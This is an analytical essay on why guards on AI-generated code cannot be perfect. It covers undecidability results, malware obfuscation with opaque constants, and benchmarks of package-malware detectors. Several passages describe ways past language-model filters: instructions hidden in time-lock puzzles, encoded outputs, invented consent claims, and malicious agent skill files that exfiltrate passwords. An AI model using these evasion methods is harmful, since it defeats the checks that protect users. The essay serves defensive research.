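Anthropic blocks some techniques that it concedes defenders regularly use, such as ways of evading antivirus software, because of the harm they can do. It accepts wrongly blocking more harmless users because it considers failing to block harmful ones much worse. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says that whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation.

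Several of the categories can't be applied by looking at the code alone. The prohibited list includes encryption "for extortion" and sending stolen data to devices the data's owner doesn't control, so a classifier has to infer what the code is for or who owns the data. For vulnerability research, Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, but allow searches for flaws those models can find. As other companies' models improve, the same output could move from high-risk to low-risk.

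Article 6 of the Budapest Convention covers making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the treaty's main computer offences. According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but decided that this would be too hard to prove and would make the rule almost useless. They also rejected covering every program, because guilt would then depend entirely on the person's intent. Under the compromise, the program must be designed or adapted primarily for an offence, and the person must intend it to be used for one. Article 6 explicitly excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system.

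The drafters expected the wording about primary design to exclude most dual-use programs. So an extortionist who obtained an ordinary backup tool would probably not violate Article 6, but using it to lock a victim's files would violate the convention's rule on data interference. A guard has to decide before anyone has run the program, so it can't wait for such evidence of use and intent as a court can.

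Google's rules for monitoring apps rely more on what reviewers can see. Google permits these apps only if developers design and market them exclusively for parents monitoring children or employers monitoring employees. The apps must not hide what they do and must show a permanent notification and a recognisable icon. Nobody may use them to track a spouse, even with the spouse's permission. This last rule avoids the question of whether consent is genuine, but it also excludes couples who do agree. It doesn't stop an abuser from installing a permitted app on a partner's phone and claiming that the phone belongs to a child.

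### Using context without trusting it

If consent and authorisation determine whether a program is harmful, a check that ignores them discards information that could reduce its errors. The previous section showed why ignoring them may still be reasonable. A check usually receives the user's own account, which is easy to invent.

An example with made-up numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose again that 2% of the users who want a program are harmful, and that missing a harmful user is as bad as wrongly blocking 20 harmless ones. The check should then block whenever the probability of harm is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. At first, 90% of harmless users say they own the files the program will act on, but only 20% of harmful users do. The probability of harm is then about 0.5% among users who say this and about 14% among those who don't, so the check blocks the second group and catches 80% of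 the harmful users.

Once harmful users learn this, they all give the explanation. The probability of harm among users who give it rises to about 2.2%, still below the threshold, so every harmful user gets the program. If the check still blocks everyone who gives no explanation, it blocks only harmless people, nearly 10% of all users. Evidence that is harder to copy, such as a verified identity, would lose its value more slowly.

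Privacy International makes a similar objection to Google's 2020 stalkerware policy in *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification*. It argues that the parental and workplace monitoring apps the policy permits are technically identical to stalkerware, and that Google should build protections into the operating system based on what apps can do, rather than rely on developers' goodwill.

Under Google's *Use of the isMonitoringTool Flag*, developers of monitoring apps must now declare in the app's code whether it is for children, employees or something else. Reviewers compare the declaration with the app's description, and the phone then warns its user that a monitoring app is present. The warning appears even if the person who installed the app lied about their reason for installing it.

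A guard on generated code could allow a monitoring program only if it displays a permanent notice, or a load tester only if it first checks for the target owner's permission, and apply the same condition to every user. This would protect people from users who run the program as delivered, but anyone who can edit the code could remove the safeguard.

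## What can and cannot be decided about a program's behaviour

A guard that allows a load tester only if the program first checks for permission must establish that the check happens on every input. This is a question about the program's behaviour, and a theorem from the early 1950s shows that no algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every program. An algorithm can still be right about most programs, or about all programs of a restricted kind.

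### From halting to harm

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every input and always finishes. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that it is undecidable whether a given program eventually halts or runs forever.

Evans explains the proof in plain words in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Suppose a program called HALTS could always tell whether a program will halt. Someone could then write a second program that runs HALTS on its own code, loops forever if HALTS predicts that it will halt, and halts otherwise. Either prediction is wrong, so HALTS cannot exist. Running a program doesn't settle whether it will halt either, because a program that is still running after a million steps may halt at the next one.

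The same difficulty carries over to harm. Take any program M and build a new program, W(M), with two steps:

1. Simulate M without letting it act on the real system.
2. If the simulation finishes, perform a harmful action, such as erasing the disk.

W(M) runs M and then erases the disk. If M runs forever, W(M) never reaches the second step and does no harm, so W(M) is harmful exactly when M halts. A perfect detector of harm could therefore be used to find out whether any program M halts, by pasting M into the template for W(M) and running the detector on the result. No algorithm can determine this for every M, so no perfect detector exists.

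This works only if the simulation in step 1 is harmless. If M itself infected files and then ran forever, a detector would correctly flag the combined program even though M never halts. Evans avoids this by redirecting everything M writes to a temporary copy of the file system, which disappears afterwards.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, covers every property that depends only on a program's behaviour. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. Whether a program ever erases a disk, ever opens a network connection, or sorts any list correctly is therefore undecidable. By contrast, a simple search can determine whether the word "encrypt" appears in the code, because that is a property of the text.

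Rice considered only the results programs return, so Amer and colleagues prove a version of his theorem for traces of actions. They show that any behavioural rule that forbids some programs and permits others is undecidable. Their proof uses the same two steps, with any forbidden program in place of the disk eraser. If the rule forbids programs that do nothing, the proof uses a permitted program instead.

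### Cohen's contradictory virus

Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, applied this kind of reasoning to malware in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He imagines a procedure D that correctly determines whether any program is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. He then describes a program that runs D on itself and infects others only if D reports that it isn't a virus. If D reports a virus, the program infects nothing, and if D reports no virus, the program starts infecting, so D is wrong either way.

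Cohen argued that examining behaviour instead of appearance doesn't help. By his definition, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) acts as a virus only when its input is a new version of itself. To know beforehand whether an input will trigger this, a detector would have to judge the input, which is itself a program. This objection applies to predicting behaviour. A monitor that can stop each action as it happens has an easier task and can enforce some policies exactly.

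He also conceded that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. If a virus always puts 1234567 on the first line of the files it infects, a guard can refuse to run files that start that way. An attacker who knows this can change the line to 123456.

### Guards that cannot be perfect

Amer and colleagues work out what undecidability means for a guard on a language model. They treat the model as a generator, which takes a prompt and a random seed and returns a finite string. A policy is a set of forbidden strings, and a guard is an algorithm that sees the prompt as well as the output and always finishes. They define three standards for guards:

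- A **sound** guard blocks every forbidden output.
- A **permissive** guard passes every permitted output.
- An **exact** guard does both.

Building a guard is difficult only if it must be both sound and permissive, since blocking everything makes it sound and passing everything makes it permissive. The paper's main theorem is that, for a generator that can emit any finite string with some choice of prompt and seed, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

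If a policy is decidable, an exact guard can run the algorithm that decides it. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string is forbidden. They can search through prompts and seeds until they find a pair that produces the string, then give the guard that prompt and the string. The guard's verdict settles whether the string is forbidden, so the policy is decidable.

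If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of the exceptions, but no exact guard exists. A sound guard therefore blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

The guard in this theorem may read the prompt, so knowing the request doesn't remove the limit. Using a language model as the guard or letting the guard make random choices doesn't remove it either. Amer and colleagues show that any guard that makes random choices but always finishes is wrong at least half the time on some output.

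The impossibility of an exact guard requires only that the model can emit the program W(M) for every M, although M can be arbitrarily long. This is weaker than the assumption that the model can emit every string, which is strong and may not hold for real models.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already used Rice's theorem in *LLM Censorship* to show that no filter can reliably determine which generated programs are permissible. Amer and colleagues credit them and add the exact condition under which a perfect guard exists. Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument for outputs of limited length, where Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Suppose a forbidden text stays forbidden when encoded, provided the user can decode it, and a model will apply any encoding a user describes. Then any output could be an encoded forbidden text. Without information about which codes its users can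 reverse, a filter has to block everything or nothing.

That conclusion depends on a very strict policy, which forbids a text merely because somebody might decode it into something harmful. A company that runs generated code on its own servers can also put a guard after the decoding step, but not when users decode and run the code on their own computers.

### What testing can confirm

An algorithm can list all harmful programs, as Amer and colleagues show, but no algorithm can list all the safe ones without including harmful ones. The algorithm for harmful programs runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps, and so on. Whenever a program performs a harmful action, the algorithm adds it to the list. Every harmful program eventually appears on the list, and the same method works when the harm may occur on any of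 infinitely many inputs. If a second algorithm could list the safe programs, anyone could decide whether a program was harmful by waiting to see which list it appeared on, but that question is undecidable.

The Rice–Shapiro theorem describes more generally which behavioural properties such waiting can confirm. A property can be confirmed if some procedure eventually returns "yes" for every program that has it and never returns "yes" for any other program, though it may run forever on those. According to the theorem, if a program has such a property, some finite part of its behaviour guarantees it, so any program that shares that part has the property too, whatever else it does.

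The main step of the proof takes a program p that has the property and builds a program q that imitates p, except that before each action q runs the confirming procedure on its own text for a limited time, which is longer for longer inputs and later actions. If the procedure returns "yes" within that time, q stops acting for good. If the procedure never returned "yes", q would behave exactly like p and so have the property, and the procedure would have to confirm it. The procedure must therefore return "yes" at some point, so q copies only a finite part of p's behaviour. Since the procedure confirmed q, that finite part already has the property. A similar construction shows that adding further behaviour can't take the property away.

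A tester who sees only a program's inputs and outputs can prove it harmful from a single run but can't prove it safe from any finite number of runs, because some other program behaves identically in all of them and does harm on the next input. No procedure can always confirm that a program behaves exactly like a trusted backup tool, even when it does.

A checker that reads the code is subject to the same theorem, so it can't recognise every program that behaves safely. Unlike a tester, though, it can recognise some safe programs from the way they are written, such as a program that contains no command for deleting anything.

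### When the answer exists but costs too much

Even when a question is decidable, answering it can take too long. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) examines how much a program's text reveals beyond its inputs and outputs. It notes that testing can't feasibly distinguish a program that responds to one randomly chosen input from one that never responds. If the secret input has 64 bits, a tester who tries a billion inputs a second for a year covers about 0.17% of the possibilities.

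An attacker might try to obfuscate a program so that its text reveals nothing that people couldn't efficiently learn by running it. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. They constructed functions with a hidden property that is easy to compute from any program that implements them, even an obfuscated one, but nearly impossible to guess from inputs and outputs alone. This result supports reading code as well as testing it. However, they designed those functions for the proof, so an obfuscator might still work well on ordinary malware.

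They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to achieve this if four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In a later survey, they reduce the number to three and note that many assumptions behind earlier attempts turned out to be false.

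For such pairs of programs, this kind of obfuscation would remove the clues in names, comments and layout. That would defeat a guard that relied on those clues without affecting one that judged only inputs and outputs. The definition doesn't require obfuscation to hide differences between programs that behave differently.

A guard may also have less computing time than the program it checks. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, build on this imbalance using time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the paper, use this function:

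f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

Here p and q are large secret primes, and t sets the length of the delay. Someone who knows p and q can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) and finish almost at once. Everyone else, under the usual assumption, has to start from r and square t times in a row, and extra processors don't speed this up.

The first theorem concerns checks on the request. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle, then uses the puzzle in place of the random choices that would normally generate an innocent-looking prompt. A specially constructed model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from a normal one. No real model is known to work this way, and the 2025 version calls the construction contrived.

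The second theorem concerns checks on the output. For every model there is another, about equally fast, that produces harmful outputs. No efficient filter can distinguish these from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The puzzle here takes so long to solve that only an idealised measure of harm, which represents the output's eventual effects in the world, can do it. Ball and colleagues concede that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise in an output.

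This second result applies less directly to code. A program with encrypted instructions has to decrypt them before a computer can carry them out, so if decryption were impossible in practice, the instructions couldn't do any harm. More realistically, a program might spend a day decrypting its instructions, and a guard with one second per program can't find out what it will do after that. But the guard can block any program that contains a command for executing decrypted data.

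### What the theorems leave open

Real models produce outputs of limited length, and there are only finitely many programs of up to, say, 10,000 characters. A complete list of the harmful ones therefore exists, and a guard could in principle check each output against it. Amer and colleagues show that no single algorithm can produce the correct list for every length limit. If one could, it could be used to judge any program by producing the list for that program's length, which no algorithm can do. This doesn't rule out a good guard for one particular limit, but a list covering every possible program would be far too long to use.

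Real computers also have limited memory, which makes halting decidable. If a program returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat forever, so a tester only has to simulate as many steps as there are possible states. Evans applies this to a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2^131,072 possible states. That number has 39,457 digits, so the method is useless in practice even on so small a machine.

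A limit on running time is more useful, because a guard can then run the program on a given input for the full number of steps allowed and see whether it does harm. A company can set such a limit by stopping every program after a million steps, which also prevents any harm the program would have done later.

Checking every input is harder than checking one, even when the program always finishes. For example, a program might take a number k, simulate another program M for k steps, and erase the disk if M has halted by then. It finishes for every k, and its running time is easy to predict. But some k triggers the erasure if and only if M eventually halts, so no algorithm can decide, for all programs like this one, whether a dangerous input exists. A fixed limit on the number of steps, applied to all inputs, makes the question decidable in principle, because a program that stops after a million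 steps can read only a limited amount of input. That leaves a finite number of cases, though often too many to try.

The theorems also set no minimum for the average error rate, because a guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings that no user ever receives. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small number δ, Amer and colleagues show that some sound guard wrongly blocks a permitted output less than a fraction δ of the time. Finitely many outputs account for nearly all of the probability, so the guard can hold a list of the permitted ones among them and block everything else. Someone would still have to label the list correctly, and no algorithm can do this for every possible list, so the argument shows that a low error rate is possible without showing how to achieve it.

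A low average isn't enough if an attacker chooses the outputs. Let α be the probability that a given use of the model comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least damage such an output does. The expected loss per use is at least:

loss ≥ α × σ × λ

If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time and does at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. This bound doesn't depend on the guard's error rate on ordinary requests. It would also apply to a decidable policy with an imperfect guard, so it doesn't result from undecidability.

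### Rejecting what cannot be analysed

A guard can avoid having to decide every case by passing only the programs it can show to be safe and blocking all others, including those it can't analyse. Such a guard is sound, and the theorems guarantee only that it will block some safe programs. Cohen had already considered accepting false alarms and some missed viruses to detect a large number of viruses. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) instead proposes a form of risk assessment that is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

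The theorem concerns how many program texts a strict guard blocks. Many different texts behave identically, so a user whose program is blocked may still be able to get the same behaviour from another one. Suppose the policy forbids a fixed set of actions. Any program can go inside a wrapper that checks each action before it happens and stops the program if the action is forbidden. A wrapped program is safe whatever is inside it, so a guard only has to verify that the wrapper is there. If the original program was safe, the wrapper never stops it, and the wrapped version behaves the same way.

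Every safe behaviour therefore has at least one version that a simple guard can approve, even though no guard can recognise all of them. Evans also points out that the impossibility result doesn't rule out modifying suspicious programs instead of classifying them.

This approach suits generated code better than antivirus software. An antivirus scanner has to judge programs that strangers wrote, in whatever form they arrive. A model's developer can have the model write its programs in an approved form and try again when the guard can't analyse the result. The approach works only as well as the list of forbidden actions, though. Forbidding file encryption would rule out backup tools, but allowing it lets ransomware through.

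### A script that a guard can check exactly

The simplest approved form is a language with no loops. Suppose a company lets a model write maintenance scripts that can copy or delete a folder, print a name, set a variable to a fixed value, and choose between two branches by comparing a variable with a fixed value. Scripts can't repeat a step, jump backwards or start another program. The company's policy forbids any script from deleting the folder `archive/`.

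The model writes this script, whose inputs are a month from 1 to 12 and a mode, either "test" or "live":

```
1. copy reports/ to backup/
2. if month = 12: set target to archive/
   otherwise:     set target to temp/
3. if mode = test: print target
   otherwise:      delete target
```

There are 24 possible inputs, but they follow only four paths.

| Month | Mode | Actions after the copy |
|---|---|---|
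| 12 | test | Prints "archive/" |
| 12 | live | Deletes `archive/` |
| 1 to 11 | test | Prints "temp/" |
| 1 to 11 | live | Deletes `temp/` |

The guard follows all four paths, finds the forbidden deletion in the second row and blocks the script. A tester who tried one input at random would miss the deletion 23 times out of 24.

Suppose the model adds a line before step 3 that sets the mode to "test" whenever the month is 12. Then no input can make the script delete `archive/`, so the guard passes it. A cruder check that blocked any script containing both a delete command and the name `archive/` would reject both versions. The path-following guard is exact because every script ends, each operation's effect is known, and the conditions are simple enough for the guard to determine which paths an input can follow.

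An exact analysis can still take a lot of computation. Each independent condition can double the number of paths, so a script with 30 of them may have more than a billion. The guard also relies on an accurate description of what each operation does. If `temp/` were a link to `archive/`, and deleting a link also deleted the folder behind it, the guard would pass a script that destroys the archive.

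The language can grow a little without losing the guarantee. It can include a loop that runs exactly 12 times, for example, because the guard can treat the loop as 12 copies of the same steps. Unrestricted loops would remove the guarantee. Evans shows that three instructions are enough to express any program, given unlimited memory: add one to a stored number, subtract one from it, and jump to another line, possibly an earlier one, if that number is zero. Rice's theorem applies again if the language includes those instructions, or a command that runs arbitrary text as a program. Many jobs that move, copy or rename files would fit the restricted language, but a web server would not, because it has to keep waiting for the next visitor.

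## Examining the code without running it

The guard at the end of the previous section could follow every path because its scripts had no loops. Models usually write in full programming languages such as Python or JavaScript, where no tool can do this for every program. Practical static analysis therefore approximates by looking for features that harmful programs tend to have. The methods differ mainly in how much of the program's structure they use.

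### Four methods on the same program

The program from the opening example has five steps:

```
1. create a random key
2. for each file in the folder:
3.     write a copy encrypted with the key
4.     delete the original
5. save the key to the location the user gave
```

The backup user and the extortionist receive the same five steps, so a static method must report the same thing about both. A second version helps show what the methods can tell apart. Its step 5 sends the key to a fixed web address and keeps no copy, which would suit an extortionist because the victim never has the key.

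The oldest method compares code with signatures of known malware. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) described virus scanners as relying largely on databases of patterns for malicious sequences of bytes or instructions. No database contains a program that a model has just written, so neither version would match unless the model had reproduced known ransomware.

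Matching patterns in a program's syntax tree depends less on exact wording than searching its text does. A parser turns the code into a tree in which, for example, a loop is a node and the steps inside it are its branches. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes two tools that work roughly this way. Bandit builds the tree of a Python program and runs security checks on it, and Semgrep uses rules that follow the syntax of the source code. A rule could look for a loop that encrypts a file and then deletes the original, whatever names the programmer chose. It would also match any legitimate backup tool that does the same, and it would miss a program that overwrites the original instead of deleting it unless someone added a rule for that.

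A tool can also list a program's sensitive operations. For example, capa, from the FLARE team at the security company Mandiant, reports what an executable file can do, such as install services or communicate over the web. The list for the first version would contain reading, encrypting, writing and deleting files, and the list for the second would add network access. The list doesn't show how the operations are connected, so a program that encrypted one file and deleted an unrelated temporary one would produce the same entries as the first version.

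Taint analysis, as Semgrep's documentation describes it, tracks data from a source to a sink through steps such as assignments and function calls, unless a "sanitizer" makes the data safe on the way. A simplified rule in Datadog's *Finding malicious PyPI packages through static code analysis* (2022) treats a computer's name and two secret Amazon access keys as sources and any web request as a sink, and flags Python code in which data from a source reaches a sink. Taint analysis can follow data even when its value changes. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example y = x + 1, where y is tainted if x is, even though their values differ.

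In the encryption program, an analyst could mark the new key as a source, and file writes and web requests as sinks. Taint analysis would then show that the first version writes the key to a path supplied by the user, and that the second sends it only to a fixed address. The analyst could also trace each file's contents into the encrypted copy, which would show that the program deletes the files it has just encrypted. The settings have to suit the purpose, however. A rule that looks for privacy leaks might treat encryption as a sanitizer, because outsiders can't read the result, but a rule for ransomware has to keep tracking data after it is encrypted.

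| Method | Key saved where the user chooses | Key sent to a fixed web address |
|---|---|---|
| Known signatures | No match | No match |
| Syntax-tree pattern | Encrypts and deletes files in a loop | The same |
| List of operations | Reads, encrypts, writes and deletes files | The same, plus network access |
| Taint analysis | Key goes to a path supplied as input | Key leaves the machine, and no copy stays |

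The middle column applies to both the backup user and the extortionist. Even the more alarming result in the right column doesn't prove extortion, since a company's backup tool may store keys on the company's own server.

### How the trail breaks

Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar warned in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (2008) that taint tracking is quite robust on benign software but runs into several difficulties on untrusted code. Malware writers, unlike other programmers, have a reason to hide the path data takes from source to sink.

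Attackers can leave harmful code out of a program's text and have the program download it when it runs. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a package called ethereim that attackers uploaded to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Its installation script checked whether it was running on Windows, decrypted a long string and executed the result. This was a single command that downloaded more code from a website and executed that too. An analyser that reads the script can detect that it decrypts and runs something, and a rule can flag this. But the analyser can't determine what the downloaded code does, because that depends on what the website sends when the command runs.

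Python and JavaScript also let a program choose which function to call while it is running. Code can join "re" and "move" and call the function with that name, so the word "remove" never appears. Commands such as eval, which run a piece of text as code, are even harder to analyze. According to Semgrep's documentation, its data-flow engine ignores the effects of these commands on the program's state, and users should expect both false alarms and misses.

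Moser and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide even a fixed number by using "opaque constants", pieces of code that always compute the same value but make it hard for an analyser to work out which. The simpler kind loads an unpredictable 32-bit value and, for each bit in turn, combines a running result with one of two prepared numbers, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. The two numbers agree in some positions, so those positions are correct whichever number is used. The other positions come out scrambled, and two final operations set them to the correct values. An analyser has to allow for both choices at every bit, so the number of possible results doubles each time and can reach 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

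An attacker can make code harder still to analyse by using a logical formula with many clauses, in the form (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d). The code fills in random true or false values and tests whether the formula holds. The attacker has chosen a formula that can never hold, so the test always fails. To be certain of this, an analyser must solve an instance of 3-satisfiability, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

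Moser and colleagues used these constants to hide where a program jumps, where it keeps its data and which system functions it calls. They rewrote three worms that four commercial virus scanners had all recognised. Two of the scanners then recognised none of them, and the other two missed one each. A research detector that looked for behaviour, in this case a program finding its own file and copying it elsewhere, missed all three. Rewriting ordinary Linux programs with the simpler constants increased their code size by 237% on average, which would hardly deter an attacker. They concluded that static analysis needs to be complemented by dynamic analysis, because most such disguises stop working once the code runs.

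A guard on a language model checks the program before the user can rewrite it, so any obfuscation has to come from the model. If the guard rejected all code it couldn't analyse, it would also block some legitimate work, because companies obfuscate software to protect their intellectual property, as Moser and colleagues point out.

Code can be hard to analyse even when nobody is hiding anything, because most programs call library functions that other people wrote. According to GitHub's documentation, an analyser can't trace data through a library function without its source code. If the analyser assumes that tainted data passes through, it raises false alarms, and if it assumes the data doesn't, it misses real problems. Tool makers write descriptions of common libraries for the analyser to use instead, but they can't cover every library.

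### Eleven detectors on the same packages

Even if these obstacles hid nothing from an analyser, the capability-intent gap would remain, because harmless and harmful programs use the same operations. Guo and colleagues, who named the gap, measured its effect on detection by running 11 tools, in 16 variants, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign packages from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.

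The malicious packages came from five research collections and from security advisories. npm removes a package once an advisory appears, so the team recovered many of them from copies of the registry. Removing duplicates and empty placeholders left 7,787 candidates. Three experts with doctorates in the field then reviewed each one and kept it only if at least two saw a recognisable malicious action. The review took about 287 hours and eliminated 1,367 packages, more than one in six, that earlier collections had labelled malicious. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.78, which is good but leaves some disputed cases. The experts looked only at the places that two of the tested tools, GuardDog and OSSGadget, had marked as sensitive, which may have favoured those two slightly.

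The benign packages were among the most downloaded on npm. They are unlikely to contain undiscovered malware, and they tend to cause more false alarms than obscure packages because they have more code.

The table shows precision, recall and F1, where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Some rows cover two or three variants of a tool.

| Tool | How it judges a package | Precision | Recall | F1 |
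|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Lists sensitive operations | 50.4% | 98.7% | 66.7% |
| Packj, run-time mode | Adds a sandbox run | 56.8% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 50.4% | 91.6% | 65.0% |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow queries | 99.8% | 46.1% | 63.1% |
| GuardDog | Syntax patterns, taint analysis, package details | 97.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| SAP, two tree-based variants | Trained on file statistics | 99.9% | 65.6–66.3% | 79.2–79.7% |
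| SAP, XGBoost variant | The same | 94.5% | 83.5% | 88.7% |
| MalPacDetector, three variants | Trained on 24 security features | 97.0–98.0% | 72.9–73.8% | 83.3–84.2% |
| Cerebro | Trained on sequences of behaviour | 99.2% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| ProfMal | Trained on graphs of behaviour | 97.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| SocketAI | Language model reads the code | 98.2% | 44.4% | 61.2% |
| IntelGuard | Language model compares the code with known cases | 98.2% | 93.8% | 96.0% |

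The eleventh tool, EMPHunter, ranks packages by how unusual their installation scripts are. In tests that mixed one malicious package with 111 benign ones, it ranked the malicious one in the top ten about 80% of the time. It works only on packages that have installation scripts.

Packj's static mode looks for 56 sensitive functions and flags any package that uses one. It caught nearly all the malware, but it also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 benign packages, or 86%. Its run-time mode still flagged 4,656 of the benign packages, because many harmless packages open network connections and start other programs. Many of OSSGadget's false alarms came from words such as "curl", the name of a download tool, in comments and instruction files that never run.

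One of GENIE's queries errs in the opposite direction by requiring at least three different pieces of system information to flow into the same web request. Such a flow is strong evidence of spying, but the query misses code that steals only one or two pieces.

GuardDog did best among the tools that don't use a language model. Guo and colleagues credit its taint rules, which require a complete path from sensitive data to the network, and its list of known harmless installation scripts. But by their own counts, over 90% of its detections came from two of its 22 rules, which look for abuse of installation scripts and for suspicious web addresses, so those two rules may better explain its result. GuardDog caught only 7% of the packages that build and run code on the fly.

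Combinations of operations were often more revealing than single operations. One SAP variant caught 3.2% of packages that only collected data about the machine, but 79.3% of those that collected data and sent it elsewhere. Adding a second tool doesn't always help. If a guard flags everything that either GuardDog or static Packj flags, precision falls from 97% to 50%. If it flags only what both flag, precision is 97.4% and recall is 89.1%, hardly better than GuardDog alone.

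The two language-model tools used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, but their recall differed by 49 points. IntelGuard retrieves similar cases from a knowledge base built on more than 8,000 threat reports and has the model judge the code against them. SocketAI has the model judge the code without such cases. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to how each tool organises the evidence, and the retrieved cases probably explain much of it. But SocketAI also instructs the model to challenge any suspicious findings and reads no more than 20 files per package, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cases. The team also had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, and the commercial product may do better.

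Nearly half of the test packages were malicious, which makes precision look much better than it would be in use. GuardDog's figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.5%. If only 10 packages in 10,000 were malicious, its precision would be about 3.5%. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector tuned to a lower false positive rate, 0.1%. It scanned 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and produced four or five alerts a day, of which about 2.5 were malicious packages and 2 were false alarms. One person can check that many, though nobody knows how many malicious packages the detector missed.

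### When malware became simpler

Guo and colleagues also compared packages from different years. The SAP variant that uses a single decision tree caught 87.2% of the malware published in 2021 but only 39.5% of the malware from 2023. The malware had become simpler over those two years, although such declines are usually attributed to better disguises. The share of malicious packages that used encoding to disguise their contents fell from 16.6% to 5.3%, and the average number of sensitive function calls fell from 12.5 to 6.8. Many newer packages did little more than run a single shell command.

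SAP was trained on only 102 samples, from which it learned to treat scrambled, random-looking text as a sign of malware. When attackers stopped scrambling their code, SAP could no longer distinguish it from benign code, which Guo and colleagues call "concept convergence". Attackers could leave their code unscrambled because npm doesn't scan packages before publication, and 80.3% of the malware in the study used no evasion technique. ProfMal, a much newer tool that represents each program in more detail, also fell from 90.4% to 65.9% over the same period, so the problem wasn't limited to SAP's crude statistics.

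Static Packj stayed above 97% throughout, since malware can't avoid sensitive operations, but it raises too many false alarms for this to be of much use. IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 onward. GuardDog dipped and then recovered, which the study attributes to updates of its rules. But the team ran every tool with fixed settings on all years, so the recovery may only mean that abuse of installation scripts, which GuardDog's rules cover well, had become more common again.

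Hand-written rules can also miss new malware. Datadog replaced GuardDog's old rules partly because they fitted known examples too closely (*Introducing GuardDog 3.0*, June 2026). The new version separates capabilities, such as making network connections, from threat indicators, such as the names of sensitive files, and looks for places in the code where the two occur together. It then gives the package a risk score out of 10. Datadog describes the individual rules as weak signals rather than proof.

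### Letting a second stage decide

Even when a pattern is only a weak signal, a tool can use it to choose what to examine more closely. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on skill files, which are documents that give a coding agent instructions for a particular kind of task and often include scripts to run. A malicious skill file might tell the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The test set contained 1,500 real, benign skill files and 150 malicious ones that researchers had written by hand.

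Two existing scanners performed poorly even at their most favourable settings. ClawVet, which uses 54 hand-written patterns, flagged 50.4% of the benign files. Cisco's SkillScanner flagged 17.4% of the benign files and caught fewer than half of the malicious ones. Harmless documentation is full of the words these tools search for.

SkillGate's first stage searches for 530 patterns. On its own, this stage did better overall than either scanner, but it raised too many false alarms to be practical. It matched 135 of the 150 malicious files, but also 406 benign ones, or 27.1% of the benign files. SkillGate then gives a language model each match with up to 500 characters of surrounding text on either side, and the model classifies the file as malicious or benign. With this step, false alarms fell to an average of 17 files, or 1.13%.

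The judge also cleared some files that were malicious, so recall fell from 90.0% to 76.9%. Another 15 malicious files contained none of the patterns, so they never reached the judge. When the same model read every file in full, recall was 80.4% and the false positive rate was 1.76%, but it processed more than four times as much text. Using extracts therefore saves a lot of money with a small loss of recall. The results might be worse against real attackers, because Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know that SkillGate exists. Someone who had read its published patterns could try to avoid them.

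### From packages to freshly generated code

Generated programs are in some ways easier to analyse than packages. They are often short, so an analyser can follow more paths, and models normally write readable code unless asked not to. But most of the npm malware was readable too, and half of the variants in the table still missed more than a quarter of it. An analyser can see the values in readable code, but it still has to distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones that use the same operations.

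Much of the evidence that package scanners use doesn't exist for a newly generated program. GuardDog checks whether a package's name imitates a popular one and whether someone has re-registered the domain of its maintainer's email address. A script that a model has just written has no maintainer and usually no installation script. On npm, 72% of the malicious packages abused installation scripts, and 21% had malicious code only in those scripts. GuardDog's 90% recall is therefore a poor guide to what it would catch in a chatbot's output.

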